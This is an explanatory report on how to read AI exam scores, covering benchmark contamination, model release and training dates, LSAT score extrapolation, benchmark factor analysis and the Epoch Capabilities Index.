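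A model may also score lower on new questions because they are harder. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on proof problems from before its cutoff than on later ones. All three models in the study did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but for some other contests the results were mixed or reversed. Contamination alone would not produce that pattern, so differences in difficulty must have affected at least some of the results.

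One way around this is to compare results that difficulty should affect equally but memory should not. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports GPT-4o's success rate in four programming languages on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. In Java, GPT-4o succeeded on 52.0% of the older tasks but only 32.8% of the newer ones, and in Scala its success rate fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. It was low but steady in OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data. If the newer tasks were simply harder, the rate should have fallen in all four languages, although a rate that is already low has less room to fall.

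Fresh exams are getting harder to find. For models with cutoffs in mid-2026, testers have only a few months from which to take clean questions, according to *Beyond Passing Tests*. A model may also have trained on data from after its stated cutoff. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, for instance, was trained mainly on data up to September 2025, then trained further on data up to May 2026. The review found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was one of the two models with a perfect score in Ku's study, but without a stated cutoff, it is harder to rule out contamination for it than for GPT-5.

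Good results on recent exams still make it hard to argue that the strongest models depend mainly on memory. In *ScienceArena* (2026), GPT-5.5 averaged 93.31% on four physics and chemistry olympiads held in 2026. *ScienceArena* cautions that a model's release date can't prove what its training data contained, and it identifies only one narrow case in which the model clearly came out before the exam. Google released the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2025, and the theory exams of that year's international chemistry and physics olympiads followed in July. Expert graders gave the model 36.71 out of 60 in chemistry and 24.1 out of 30 in physics, both just above the gold-medal threshold.

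### Reworded questions and altered answers

When no new exam is available, testers can reword the questions on an old one. A model that can work out the answers should still get them right, while one that has memorized the original text may not.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that OpenAI had also used to compare GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One version replaced the name of each key person or thing with an indirect description. Average accuracy across six models fell 7.0 percentage points, from 61.5% to 54.5%. In law it fell 19.8 points.

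The evidence for this is thin, though it would be alarming for anyone relying on a law exam score. There were only about 17 law questions, and an indirect description can make a question harder even for a lawyer who has never seen it. Accuracy on the original questions also averages 61.5% across the models but 66.0% across the subjects, when the two figures should be almost the same because the subjects are nearly equal in size. Of the two OpenAI models among the six, GPT-4o did not get worse and GPT-4o-mini lost only 3.9 points.

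Reddy and Karmakar also searched for 513 MMLU questions online and found 13.8% of them with their answers. In another test, they hid one wrong option and asked the models to reproduce it. The models gave the exact wording 14.2% of the time on average, which is suspicious, since a wrong answer can be written in many ways. The study's headline figure, that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorization, is much less persuasive because it also counts cases in which a model filled in a missing word from the question, which a model may be able to do without having seen the question before.

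In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, medical researchers changed the answers instead. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the changes, and the researchers then used 68 of the questions to compare six models on the original and altered versions. A model that has memorized the old answer can no longer choose it. But the altered question is also harder, because the test taker has to reject every other option rather than pick the best one. A model's score could therefore fall because it had memorized answers or because the questions were harder. To tell these apart, researchers would need to see how far doctors' scores fall on the same questions.

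Shuffling the options is a milder change to the questions that doesn't affect their difficulty. In *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics*, researchers shuffled the options at random, and five models still averaged above 80%. This rules out memorization of the answer letters alone, but the models could still have remembered the text of the right answers.

The best alternative to a new official exam is a set of new questions that experts write to match the old ones in topic and difficulty, then try out on people to confirm the match. This costs far more than rewording the old questions. The new questions also keep the exam's familiar style, so they can't show how much a model has gained from practice on similar exams.

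### Private test sets

Testers can also keep the questions secret. *M-GATE* (2026), a language and translation benchmark, has a public leaderboard but a private test set, and publishes only a few sample questions that don't count towards the score. OpenAI used a private set for one of GPT-4's benchmarks, HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning. GPT-4 got 95.3% of the private questions right, and 95.6% of a public set that OpenAI had kept out of the model's training data.

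When test questions are kept private, outsiders can't check them or repeat the test. Balunovic and colleagues also complain that the creators of some private mathematics benchmarks have given access only to certain organizations. Private questions can also leak, and anyone who tests a model through a company's online service has to send the company the questions. Even if the questions never leak, the model could still have been trained on similar exams.

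### How much contamination adds to a score

The most careful recent estimate comes from Spiesberger and colleagues, who contaminated models on purpose. They trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy on that half rose from 66% to about 86%. It rose just as much on the other half, which the model had not seen. Accuracy did not improve on a related benchmark, though Olmo 3 had scored close to chance there before the training.

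They then tested a more realistic amount of duplication. From Olmo 3's training data, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given question from a typical programming benchmark. Three small models trained with reworded MuSR questions at that rate scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on unseen MuSR questions than the same models did after clean training. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean model's score fell. The effect could be larger or smaller in the far bigger models that companies sell.

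This result shows a further weakness in OpenAI's comparison of flagged and unflagged questions. If training on some of an exam's questions also helps with the rest, contamination raises both scores, and comparing them misses most of the effect. A model can therefore pass OpenAI's check with a score that overstates its general ability by several points.

Estimates for current commercial models are rarer and less direct. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a study of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real software faults. Without seeing the code, models could name the faulty file from a description of the fault up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for projects outside the benchmark. The models evidently remember a good deal about the benchmark's projects, but we can't tell from this how many more faults that helps them fix.

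The effect on rankings is also uncertain. According to *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), the same overlap with training data can help one model more than another, but inflated scores don't necessarily change the order of the models. Contamination is less of a problem for judging which of two models is better than for measuring how much better it is.

### Grading a score's exposure

Readers can seldom find out what a model has read, but they can judge how easily it could have read the questions. That depends on when and where the questions appeared, when all stages of the model's training ended, and whether the model could search the web during the test. Here is how some of the scores in this report compare:

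| Score | Evidence | Exposure to the questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, written half of the bar exam | Questions from ten months after the cutoff | Low |
| GPT-4, multiple-choice half | Practice exam on sale; no questions flagged | Medium |
| GPT-4, LSAT | 39 of 100 questions flagged | High |
| 24 models, Korean mathematics exam | All models released before the exam | Low |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, April 2025 LSAT | Recent exam, but no cutoff from the developer in the sources reviewed | Unknown |
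| A model of 2026 on the July 2022 bar exam essays | Questions and GPT-4's answers online for years | High |

Angulo and colleagues designed a form for publishing contamination checks with each score. It allows the grade "unknown" because outsiders can't inspect the training data of most commercial models. They want testers to say whether they could not find out, did not try, or could not publish the answer. Few testers report even this much. Only 5% of 38 model reports, benchmark papers and outside evaluations fully described a check for direct copies of the questions, and none covered all five types that Angulo and colleagues distinguish. These percentages are rough because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed.

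When two models are compared, each model's exposure to the exam needs its own grade. Unequal exposure is a bigger problem than equal exposure, especially when the newer model could have read an exam that the older one could not. The 10 or 11 points that Spiesberger and colleagues found are a reasonable warning level until there are better figures for large models. If exposure differs and the gap is smaller than that, contamination might account for all of it. GPT-4 beat ChatGPT by 26.5 points on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, and the two models had the same cutoff, so contamination probably accounts for a small part of that lead at most. For the LSAT, where exposure was high and OpenAI published no clean score for GPT-3.5, the direction of the change is much more certain than its size. Anyone with access to both models could check whether the gap is still about 14 points on an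 LSAT from after September 2021 that neither has seen.

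## Working out how much time passed between two models

The speed of GPT-4's gain on the LSAT is its 14 points divided by the time between the two models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days later. The time between launches may differ from the time between the models themselves, because a company decides when to launch a model and may have had it for months by then.

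### When OpenAI finished the two models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 first learned to predict text, a stage called pre-training, and OpenAI then adjusted them with human feedback. OpenAI's documents give approximate dates for the end of pre-training. OpenAI (2022) wrote in the post introducing ChatGPT that the GPT-3.5 series had finished training in early 2022. In its March 2023 launch post for GPT-4, OpenAI described GPT-3.5 as a "test run" of a new training system a year earlier, which suggests about March 2022. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*.

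So GPT-4 already existed when the public first tried ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 seemed new then because OpenAI had not previously announced it (AIwire, 2022), but its pre-training had ended at least eight months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after pre-training it, and spent six of those months adjusting its behaviour.

In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz forecast that a model might pass the bar exam within 18 months. GPT-4 had finished pre-training about four months before that forecast.

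Each kind of date gives a different speed for the LSAT gain:

| Dates used | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Time between | LSAT points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 30 November 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 3.4 months | 4.1 |
| End of pre-training | Early 2022 | August 2022 | 5 to 7 months | 2.0 to 2.8 |
| Knowledge cutoff | September 2021 | September 2021 | None | Undefined |
| LSAT test | Undated version of ChatGPT | Version of 1 March 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |

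The two models share a knowledge cutoff, so cutoffs are no help in working out the time between them, though they are useful for checking contamination. Test dates wouldn't help much either, because a tester can run an old model and a new one on the same day.

Release dates are the right choice for measuring how quickly customers got better products, but the end of pre-training is better for measuring how quickly OpenAI's models improved, because most of GPT-4's exam ability came from pre-training. Across the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI used to check this, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before the second stage of training and 74.0% after it. The second stage may have mattered more for GPT-3.5. On the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT scored four percentage points higher than text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model. If later training produced that difference, early 2022 is slightly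 too early for ChatGPT's exam ability, and the true interval is shorter than five to seven months.

The time between two models has to be measured between dates of the same kind, such as two release dates. Using ChatGPT's release date and the end of GPT-4's pre-training would make GPT-4 appear three months older than its predecessor.

OpenAI's technical report also mentions a version of GPT-4 from 16 December 2022, 16 days after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI used that version only for the biology olympiad, so its date doesn't apply to the LSAT score. Still, a version of GPT-4 could reach the 99th percentile on that difficult exam three months before GPT-4 launched.

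### Extrapolating the LSAT gain

GPT-4 was 17 points short of the LSAT's maximum score of 180. If scores had kept rising at the rate given by the release dates, the time needed to close that gap would have been:

17 ÷ (14 ÷ 104) ≈ 126 days

A model should then have reached 180 on about 18 July 2023. The 95% interval for the gain is about 7 to 21 points, so the forecast date could be anywhere from early June to late November.

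Using the dates when pre-training ended gives a slower rate, but the forecast still fails. At 2.0 to 2.8 points a month, a model that could score 180 would have finished pre-training between February and the end of April 2023. After another seven months of preparation, it would have reached customers between September and about the end of November.

Scores actually rose much more slowly. Wizwand's *Human Proficiency Exam on LSAT*, a list of results from July 2024, ranks Meta's Llama 3 405B first with 81.1% of questions right, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 80% and GPT-4o with 77.4%. GPT-4 had scored 76% on OpenAI's set of questions 16 months earlier. An 81% converts to a score of about 165 on LSAC's February 2024 conversion table.

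About six weeks later, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. The Center for AI Policy estimated that o1 was in the 98th or 99th percentile on the LSAT, which corresponds to a score of about 174 or 177 on a normal curve with the test's average and spread for 2022–23. That is about the level of applicants admitted to Harvard Law School, whose median score Ku gives as 174. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which later missed only one question on an official exam, enough for a score of 180.

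| Release | Model | LSAT score | Points per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 149 | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 163 | 4.1 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 405B | About 165 | 0.1 |
| September 2024 | o1 (announced) | About 175 | About 7 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 180 | 0.6 |

The extrapolation predicted a score of 180 at least a year too early, and 22 months too early if Claude Opus 4 was the first model to reach it. A forecaster who used only the second and third rows would have predicted it too late. At 0.1 points a month, 180 would have been about a decade away in July 2024, but models reached it within ten months.

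A straight line fitted to all five rows rises by about ten points a year, while a line through only the first two rises by 49. The five-row fit is rough, because the scores come from different sets of questions under different conditions, and two of them are conversions. But an error of a few points matters much less over 30 months than over 104 days. The standard error of the difference between two LSAT scores is about 3.7 points, which works out to about 1.1 points a month over 104 days and 0.12 over 30 months.

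Extrapolating from two models also assumes that later gains will have the same cause as earlier ones. The Center for AI Policy attributes AI progress to more computing power, better training methods and what the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling", which means removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. One such limit was having to answer immediately. Ku similarly argues that reasoning models were not a continuation of the earlier trend. A forecaster could not have predicted from the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when reasoning models would arrive or how many points they would add.

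The Center for AI Policy gave only the year for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then wrote that "another year has passed" before o1. This makes the models look evenly spaced, but GPT-4 came three and a half months after GPT-3.5, and o1 came 18 months after GPT-4. As a result, the first gain looks slower than it was and the second looks faster.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1's results on 12 September, but the company released only an early version, o1-preview. At the first attempt, o1 solved 74.4% of problems from the AIME mathematics competition, while o1-preview solved 44.6%. Pairing o1's LSAT percentile with the day customers got o1-preview therefore dates o1 by the release of a weaker model.

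### What frequent releases do to a trend

OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 877 days after GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra 392 days after that. These full steps in the version number took about 29 and 13 months, while the half step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 took three and a half months.

Smaller steps have become much more frequent. Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026) shows that by July 2026 OpenAI had written guides for seven models in the GPT-5 series: GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6. These are some of the main releases from OpenAI and Anthropic since the spring of 2025:

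| Company | Model | Release | Days since the company's previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 210 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 126 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | 26 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026 | 27 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 22 |
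| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 329 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 54 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 153 |

The date for GPT-5.4 comes from changelogs.info's *All OpenAI models*, and the dates for GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Astra come from the release tracker endoflife.date. Some of these dates mark the start of a gradual release. For example, Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reported that selected organisations got Astra a few days before paying ChatGPT users.

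Between GPT-5 and GPT-6.2, OpenAI's version number changed nine times in 467 days, or once every 52 days on average. That is half the time between ChatGPT and GPT-4. A company can divide the same yearly gain among more releases, so the shorter interval doesn't show that progress doubled in speed. If LSAT scores could still rise by ten points a year, a new model every 52 days would add about 1.5 points each time. That is less than half the standard error of the difference between two scores, so each release would appear to bring no progress, even though the frequent announcements would suggest rapid progress.

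A higher version number doesn't always mean a stronger model. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Sol as a cheaper alternative to GPT-6 Astra for complex coding and professional work, at $2 per million input tokens instead of $10. If Sol scored lower than Astra on an exam, that would not show that OpenAI's progress had reversed. Sol might even be an advance, since it could do for $2 what recently cost much more, but a chart of exam scores can't show this.

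Companies also choose which older model to compare a new one with. OpenAI titled its announcement of GPT-6 Astra "A new generation of intelligence", but in at least one comparison there, it measured Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol, which was only eight weeks older. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. A comparison with GPT-5 would probably have shown a larger gain, but over 13 months instead of two. Either comparison is fair if its dates are given, but it is a mistake to combine the larger gain with the shorter interval.

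Release dates can also get closer together because companies take less time to prepare a model. About 17 months passed between GPT-4's knowledge cutoff and its release. The delay was about ten months for GPT-5, whose cutoff Ku gives as September 2024. It was four months for GPT-6 Astra, based on the cutoff of 30 April 2026 given by APIYI (2026), which sells access to the model. GPT-5 and Astra are therefore 13 months apart by release date but 19 months apart by cutoff, so any gain between them looks almost 50% faster when measured by release date. A cutoff is only a rough guide to when a company built a model. Companies can shorten the delay only so far, so this can't keep speeding up releases indefinitely.

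### When a name outlives the model

The same name can refer to different models at different times. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it told developers that the name "gpt-4" would automatically switch to newer versions. Developers who wanted the original had to ask for "gpt-4-0314", which OpenAI promised to support for only three months. A researcher who tested "gpt-4" in March and again in the autumn could therefore have tested two different models and recorded both under the same name. OpenAI still reuses names. According to its release notes, it updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 without renaming it.

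A date in the model's name largely solves this problem. Anthropic has used names such as "claude-3-opus-20240229", so readers can tell which version a tester used.

Once a company withdraws a model, researchers can't repeat a test on it through that company's service, even if they know its exact name. OpenAI stopped offering text-davinci-003 in January 2024, so nobody can repeat the first bar exam study through its service. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that requests to retired models fail, although other companies that offer its models may keep them for longer. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with enough computing power can still run it, so models such as DeepSeek-R1 are useful fixed points for later comparisons.

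### When studies test models that are already old

Researchers need time to test a model, write up the results and get them published. By then the model may no longer be the best one, and readers who take the study as current will underestimate what AI can do.

Ku's LSAT study, for example, appeared in April 2026, but GPT-5 had come out the previous August, and OpenAI had released at least four newer versions since then. Also in April, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4, one of the two models on which Ku had tested the effect of switching off reasoning. It did so on 15 June, so the model was no longer available from Anthropic when ICML, the machine-learning conference that lists Ku's paper in its 2026 programme, took place in July.

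The delay mattered little in this case because the models' scores were almost perfect, so newer models had little room to improve. It matters more on an exam where scores are still rising. If they rise ten points a year, a study published eight months after its models were released understates the best available score by about seven points.

Dating scores by publication can also distort a trend if some results take longer to publish than others. Companies publish scores on launch day, while academic results may take a year. Combining a launch-day score for an old model with an academic score for a new one therefore makes progress look slower than it was, and the reverse makes it look faster. If every study came out a year after its models, the whole trend line would move a year later but keep the same slope. Dating every score by the release of the exact model version removes this error.

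The same caution applies to the law exam study that the ABA Journal covered in July 2026. The study found little improvement from o3 to GPT-5.5. That finding may well hold for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI began releasing that month, but the study can't establish that.

### Fitting a trend over several years

A more reliable estimate uses the scores of every model tested on the exam, from every company, and orders them by release date rather than version number. The frontier on any given day is the best score so far, and its rise over time shows how quickly AI as a whole has improved at the exam. In the LSAT table, the best score passed from OpenAI to Meta, back to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, so a chart of OpenAI's models alone would have missed two of the five rows.

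Record scores can be partly luck, which inflates the frontier. Suppose ten models are equally good at the LSAT and each takes it once, with a standard error of 2.6 points. The highest score will be about four points above their true level on average. More frequent releases mean more attempts at the record, so the frontier can rise even if no model gets better. Testers can correct for this by giving each record holder a fresh exam and plotting that score instead.

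Test conditions should also stay the same where possible. OpenAI let o1 reason at its maximum setting in most of its tests, whereas in 2023 it had allowed GPT-4 only short explanations. The scoring method matters just as much. On the AIME problems, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 answers. A chart that mixed these methods could show a gain of 19 percentage points for the same model on the same date. Since reasoning is part of what improved, the fairest solution is to draw two lines, one for models under a fixed limit on length and one for models at their best setting.

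Finally, the fit should cover several years, and whoever makes it should check how much it depends on any single model. Leaving GPT-3.5 out of the LSAT table lowers the slope from about ten points a year to about seven. A reasonable estimate is therefore roughly seven to ten points a year between late 2022 and mid-2025, well below the 49 points a year implied by the two launch dates in the headline. The line has to stop there because the maximum LSAT score is 180. Measuring later progress requires a scale with more room at the top, such as Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks.

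## Testing whether the gain is general and whether it is fast

A model that gained 14 points on the LSAT may have become better at reasoning in general, or mainly better at LSAT questions. The LSAT also can't show whether progress has sped up since mid-2025, because the best models have reached its maximum score. Researchers deal with both problems by using many tests. They check whether models that do well on one test also do well on others, and they use the overlap between tests to build a scale that extends past the LSAT's maximum score.

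### Whether different tests measure one ability

The correlation between two tests is 1 if models' scores on them rise and fall together exactly, and 0 if the scores show no such tendency. Factor analysis uses the correlations between all pairs of tests in a set to look for a few underlying abilities, called factors, that could produce those correlations.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. Each benchmark's correlation with that factor (its "loading") was above 0.76. Squaring a loading gives the share of a benchmark's variation that the factor explains, so the factor explained at least 58% of the variation in every benchmark.

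Random numbers also produce some correlations by luck, so researchers need a rule for deciding how many factors are real. In parallel analysis, they generate many tables of random numbers with the same dimensions as their data, and keep a factor only if it explains more variation than the corresponding factor does in 95% of those tables. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the strongest factor explained 9.5 benchmarks' worth of variation, out of 12, well above the random threshold of 1.8. The second explained 0.9 benchmarks' worth, below its threshold of 1.6, so the researchers kept only the first. That factor accounted for 79.4% of the variation, but this figure includes some noise specific to single tests, so the tests have slightly less than that in common.

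Other studies also find a large first factor but disagree on how many others there are. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the first factor at 90%, compared with the 40 to 60% typical for people. But it used only 19 models and five benchmarks, and most of the benchmarks were in mathematics or science, so their scores would naturally agree more. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the first factor at almost 70% and finds up to three factors that beat the random threshold. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) finds five factors.

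Even a general ability that explains 75% of the variation in each of two tests leaves a lot of room for a model to be good at one and mediocre at the other. If the tests have nothing else in common, their correlation is 0.75, and a score on one explains 0.75², or about 56%, of the variation in the other. Predicting the second score from the first would then give errors only about a third smaller than guessing the average every time.

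Some pairs of tests have much less in common than that. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the correlation between HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was only 0.04. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a statistical model that allows for this by splitting each result into a general part and a part specific to the benchmark. We can think of an exam gain the same way. Some of GPT-4's 14-point gain on the LSAT came from abilities that would help on other tests, and some may have come from skills that help only on the LSAT.

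### Why a correlation is not enough

A high correlation across models doesn't show that raising a model's score on one exam will raise its scores on the others. Among children aged 5 to 15, taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both grow with age, but teaching a child new words doesn't make the child taller. Language models' exam scores have a similar common cause, since models trained with more computing power and data tend to do better at nearly everything. Drilling a model on LSAT questions may raise its LSAT score without changing this common cause.

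You can test whether a gain is general by deliberately changing one score and seeing what happens to the others. Spiesberger and colleagues came close to doing this with Olmo 3. Training the model on one reasoning benchmark didn't seem to improve its score on a related one, though scores on the two benchmarks might still be highly correlated across models.

For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, nobody outside OpenAI can run such an experiment, and two models are too few for a factor analysis. Outsiders can still check how broad the gain was. GPT-4 did better on most of the exams in OpenAI's table, so the gain was general and not confined to law, though its size varied from exam to exam.

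### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's index puts models and benchmarks on one scale. It uses item response theory, which testing experts developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability (its index score), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly the score rises as ability passes difficulty.

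Here is what the formula gives for three invented benchmarks with a slope of 0.1 and difficulties of 120, 145 and 165. The index scores are real, though rounded, and the one for GPT-3.5 belongs to a version from June 2023:

| Model | Index score | Easy test (120) | Middle test (145) | Hard test (165) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 113 | 33% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 126 | 65% | 13% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 95% | 62% | 18% |
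| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 99% | 92% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 99.5% | 95% | 71% |

On the easy test, GPT-4 scores 32 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5, but the two newest models score nearly the same. On the hard test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both do very poorly, while the two newest models are 11 points apart.

Epoch AI doesn't know the abilities, difficulties or slopes in advance. It starts with a table of actual scores, in which most models have taken only some of the tests, and estimates all three together. The links come from models that have taken more than one test. Turned round, the formula gives the distance between a model and a test, where p is the model's score:

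C − D = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ α

GPT-5's score of 95% on the easy test puts it about 30 points above that test, and its 62% on the middle test puts it about 5 points above that one, so the middle test is about 25 points harder. Knowing that gap, researchers can place models that took only the middle test on the same scale as models that took only the easy one. When models saturate a benchmark, researchers can add a harder one, and the scale continues as long as some models have useful scores on both. Epoch AI's *FAQ* confirms that the index has no maximum.

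Scores near the top or bottom of a test are a weak basis for linking it to other tests. With a slope of 0.1, the difference between 95% and 97% is worth about five index points, and a few faulty questions could produce it. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90% after being adjusted to make different benchmarks comparable.

The scale is arbitrary, like a temperature scale. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the index. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so a steady rise in scores over time would be a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

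The slopes also explain why progress can seem fast on one test and slow on another. WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. If models gain 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

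### Assumptions and objections

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the index. The paper uses a single number for simplicity and concedes that none can fully capture a model's abilities. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the number explains about 71% of the variation on average. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues take this pattern as weak evidence that the companies were optimizing for different things.

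A model can lead the field in one subject and still have a modest index score, so anyone choosing a model for legal work would learn more from good legal tests than from the index. Even a record index score doesn't guarantee good professional work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of the top two models on the index met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own staff.

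A more technical objection is that the size of a point depends on the formula's assumption that scores follow a particular S-shaped curve. With a different curve, the models might stay in nearly the same order while some gaps between them widened and others narrowed, and a steady rise might then look like an acceleration or the reverse. Ho and colleagues compare their ability scores with a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. The logarithm of the time horizon rises almost in a straight line with the ability score, which explains 85% of its variation. This is useful support, though taking a logarithm is also a choice of scale.

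The index also inherits the faults of the scores that go into it. Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions and collects other scores from outside sources, where the set-up can differ between models. The index counts contaminated scores the same as any others. Ho and colleagues also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest, hardest benchmarks, on which few models have done well.

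### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the index

Epoch AI gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a score of 126, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130. Its data has no entry for the version of ChatGPT that took the bar exam. The nearest entry is the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 113, with an interval from 105 to 118. Two later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 118 and 114, so 113 is a reasonable figure for the family, or perhaps a little low. The jump is therefore about 13 points, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 21 if the two errors are independent.

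The 13 points are easier to judge beside OpenAI's later steps. The score for GPT-6 Astra comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*:

| Step | Index points gained | Days between releases | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 13 | 104 | 46 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 24 | 877 | 10 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 19 | 392 | 18 |

The first step was the smallest of the three and by far the fastest, but much of that speed comes from ChatGPT's late release. If we instead measure from the end of one model's pre-training to the end of the next's, the gap is five to seven months and the rate falls to between 23 and 32 points a year, which is still fast.

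The pace of 46 points a year didn't last. It would have brought the record to 172 by March 2024, but the record then was 126.5, set by Claude 3 Opus and hardly higher than GPT-4's score a year earlier. No model passed 172 until Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

The formula also helps explain why GPT-4's gain looked so much larger on the bar exam than elsewhere. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 16.4 percentage points on MMLU and beat ChatGPT by 26.5 on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, a gain about 60% larger. But GPT-3.5 had already scored 70% on MMLU, where the curve is flatter. After an adjustment for guessing among four options, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) rose by 1.1 on MMLU and 1.5 on the bar exam, which makes the bar exam gain only about a third larger. The comparison is rough because the two tests may have different slopes, but it suggests that the underlying improvement was more even than the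 raw gains.

### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI estimates that the best index score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. Models without reasoning had been improving by about 6 points a year. Taken at face value, these figures mean that progress more than doubled in speed.

The apparent size of the change depends partly on whether the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is counted. Epoch AI's trend line for models without reasoning starts at GPT-4, so it leaves out that jump and begins with the slow year that followed. Adding GPT-3.5 at 113 points, dated to ChatGPT's release, raises the line's slope from 6.4 to about 8.6 points a year. Progress still sped up, but the later trend is then about 65% faster instead of more than twice as fast. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which went back to December 2021, similarly found gains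 of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after, though Epoch AI warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same change in four measures. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the rest. For three of them, the index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score, the best description was one straight line for models without reasoning and a steeper one for reasoning models. The steeper lines rose two to three times as fast and started from a higher level. The conclusion held when the researchers corrected for more frequent releases in recent years.

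The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. One possible reason is that WeirdML allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and companies had not been training models for those conditions. Another is that it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to show a change clearly.

The three measures that did accelerate lean heavily towards mathematics and programming. Programs can check answers in those subjects, so companies can train a model on huge numbers of problems and reward it for each right answer. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such a check. The finding may therefore apply better to the LSAT than to the written half of the bar exam.

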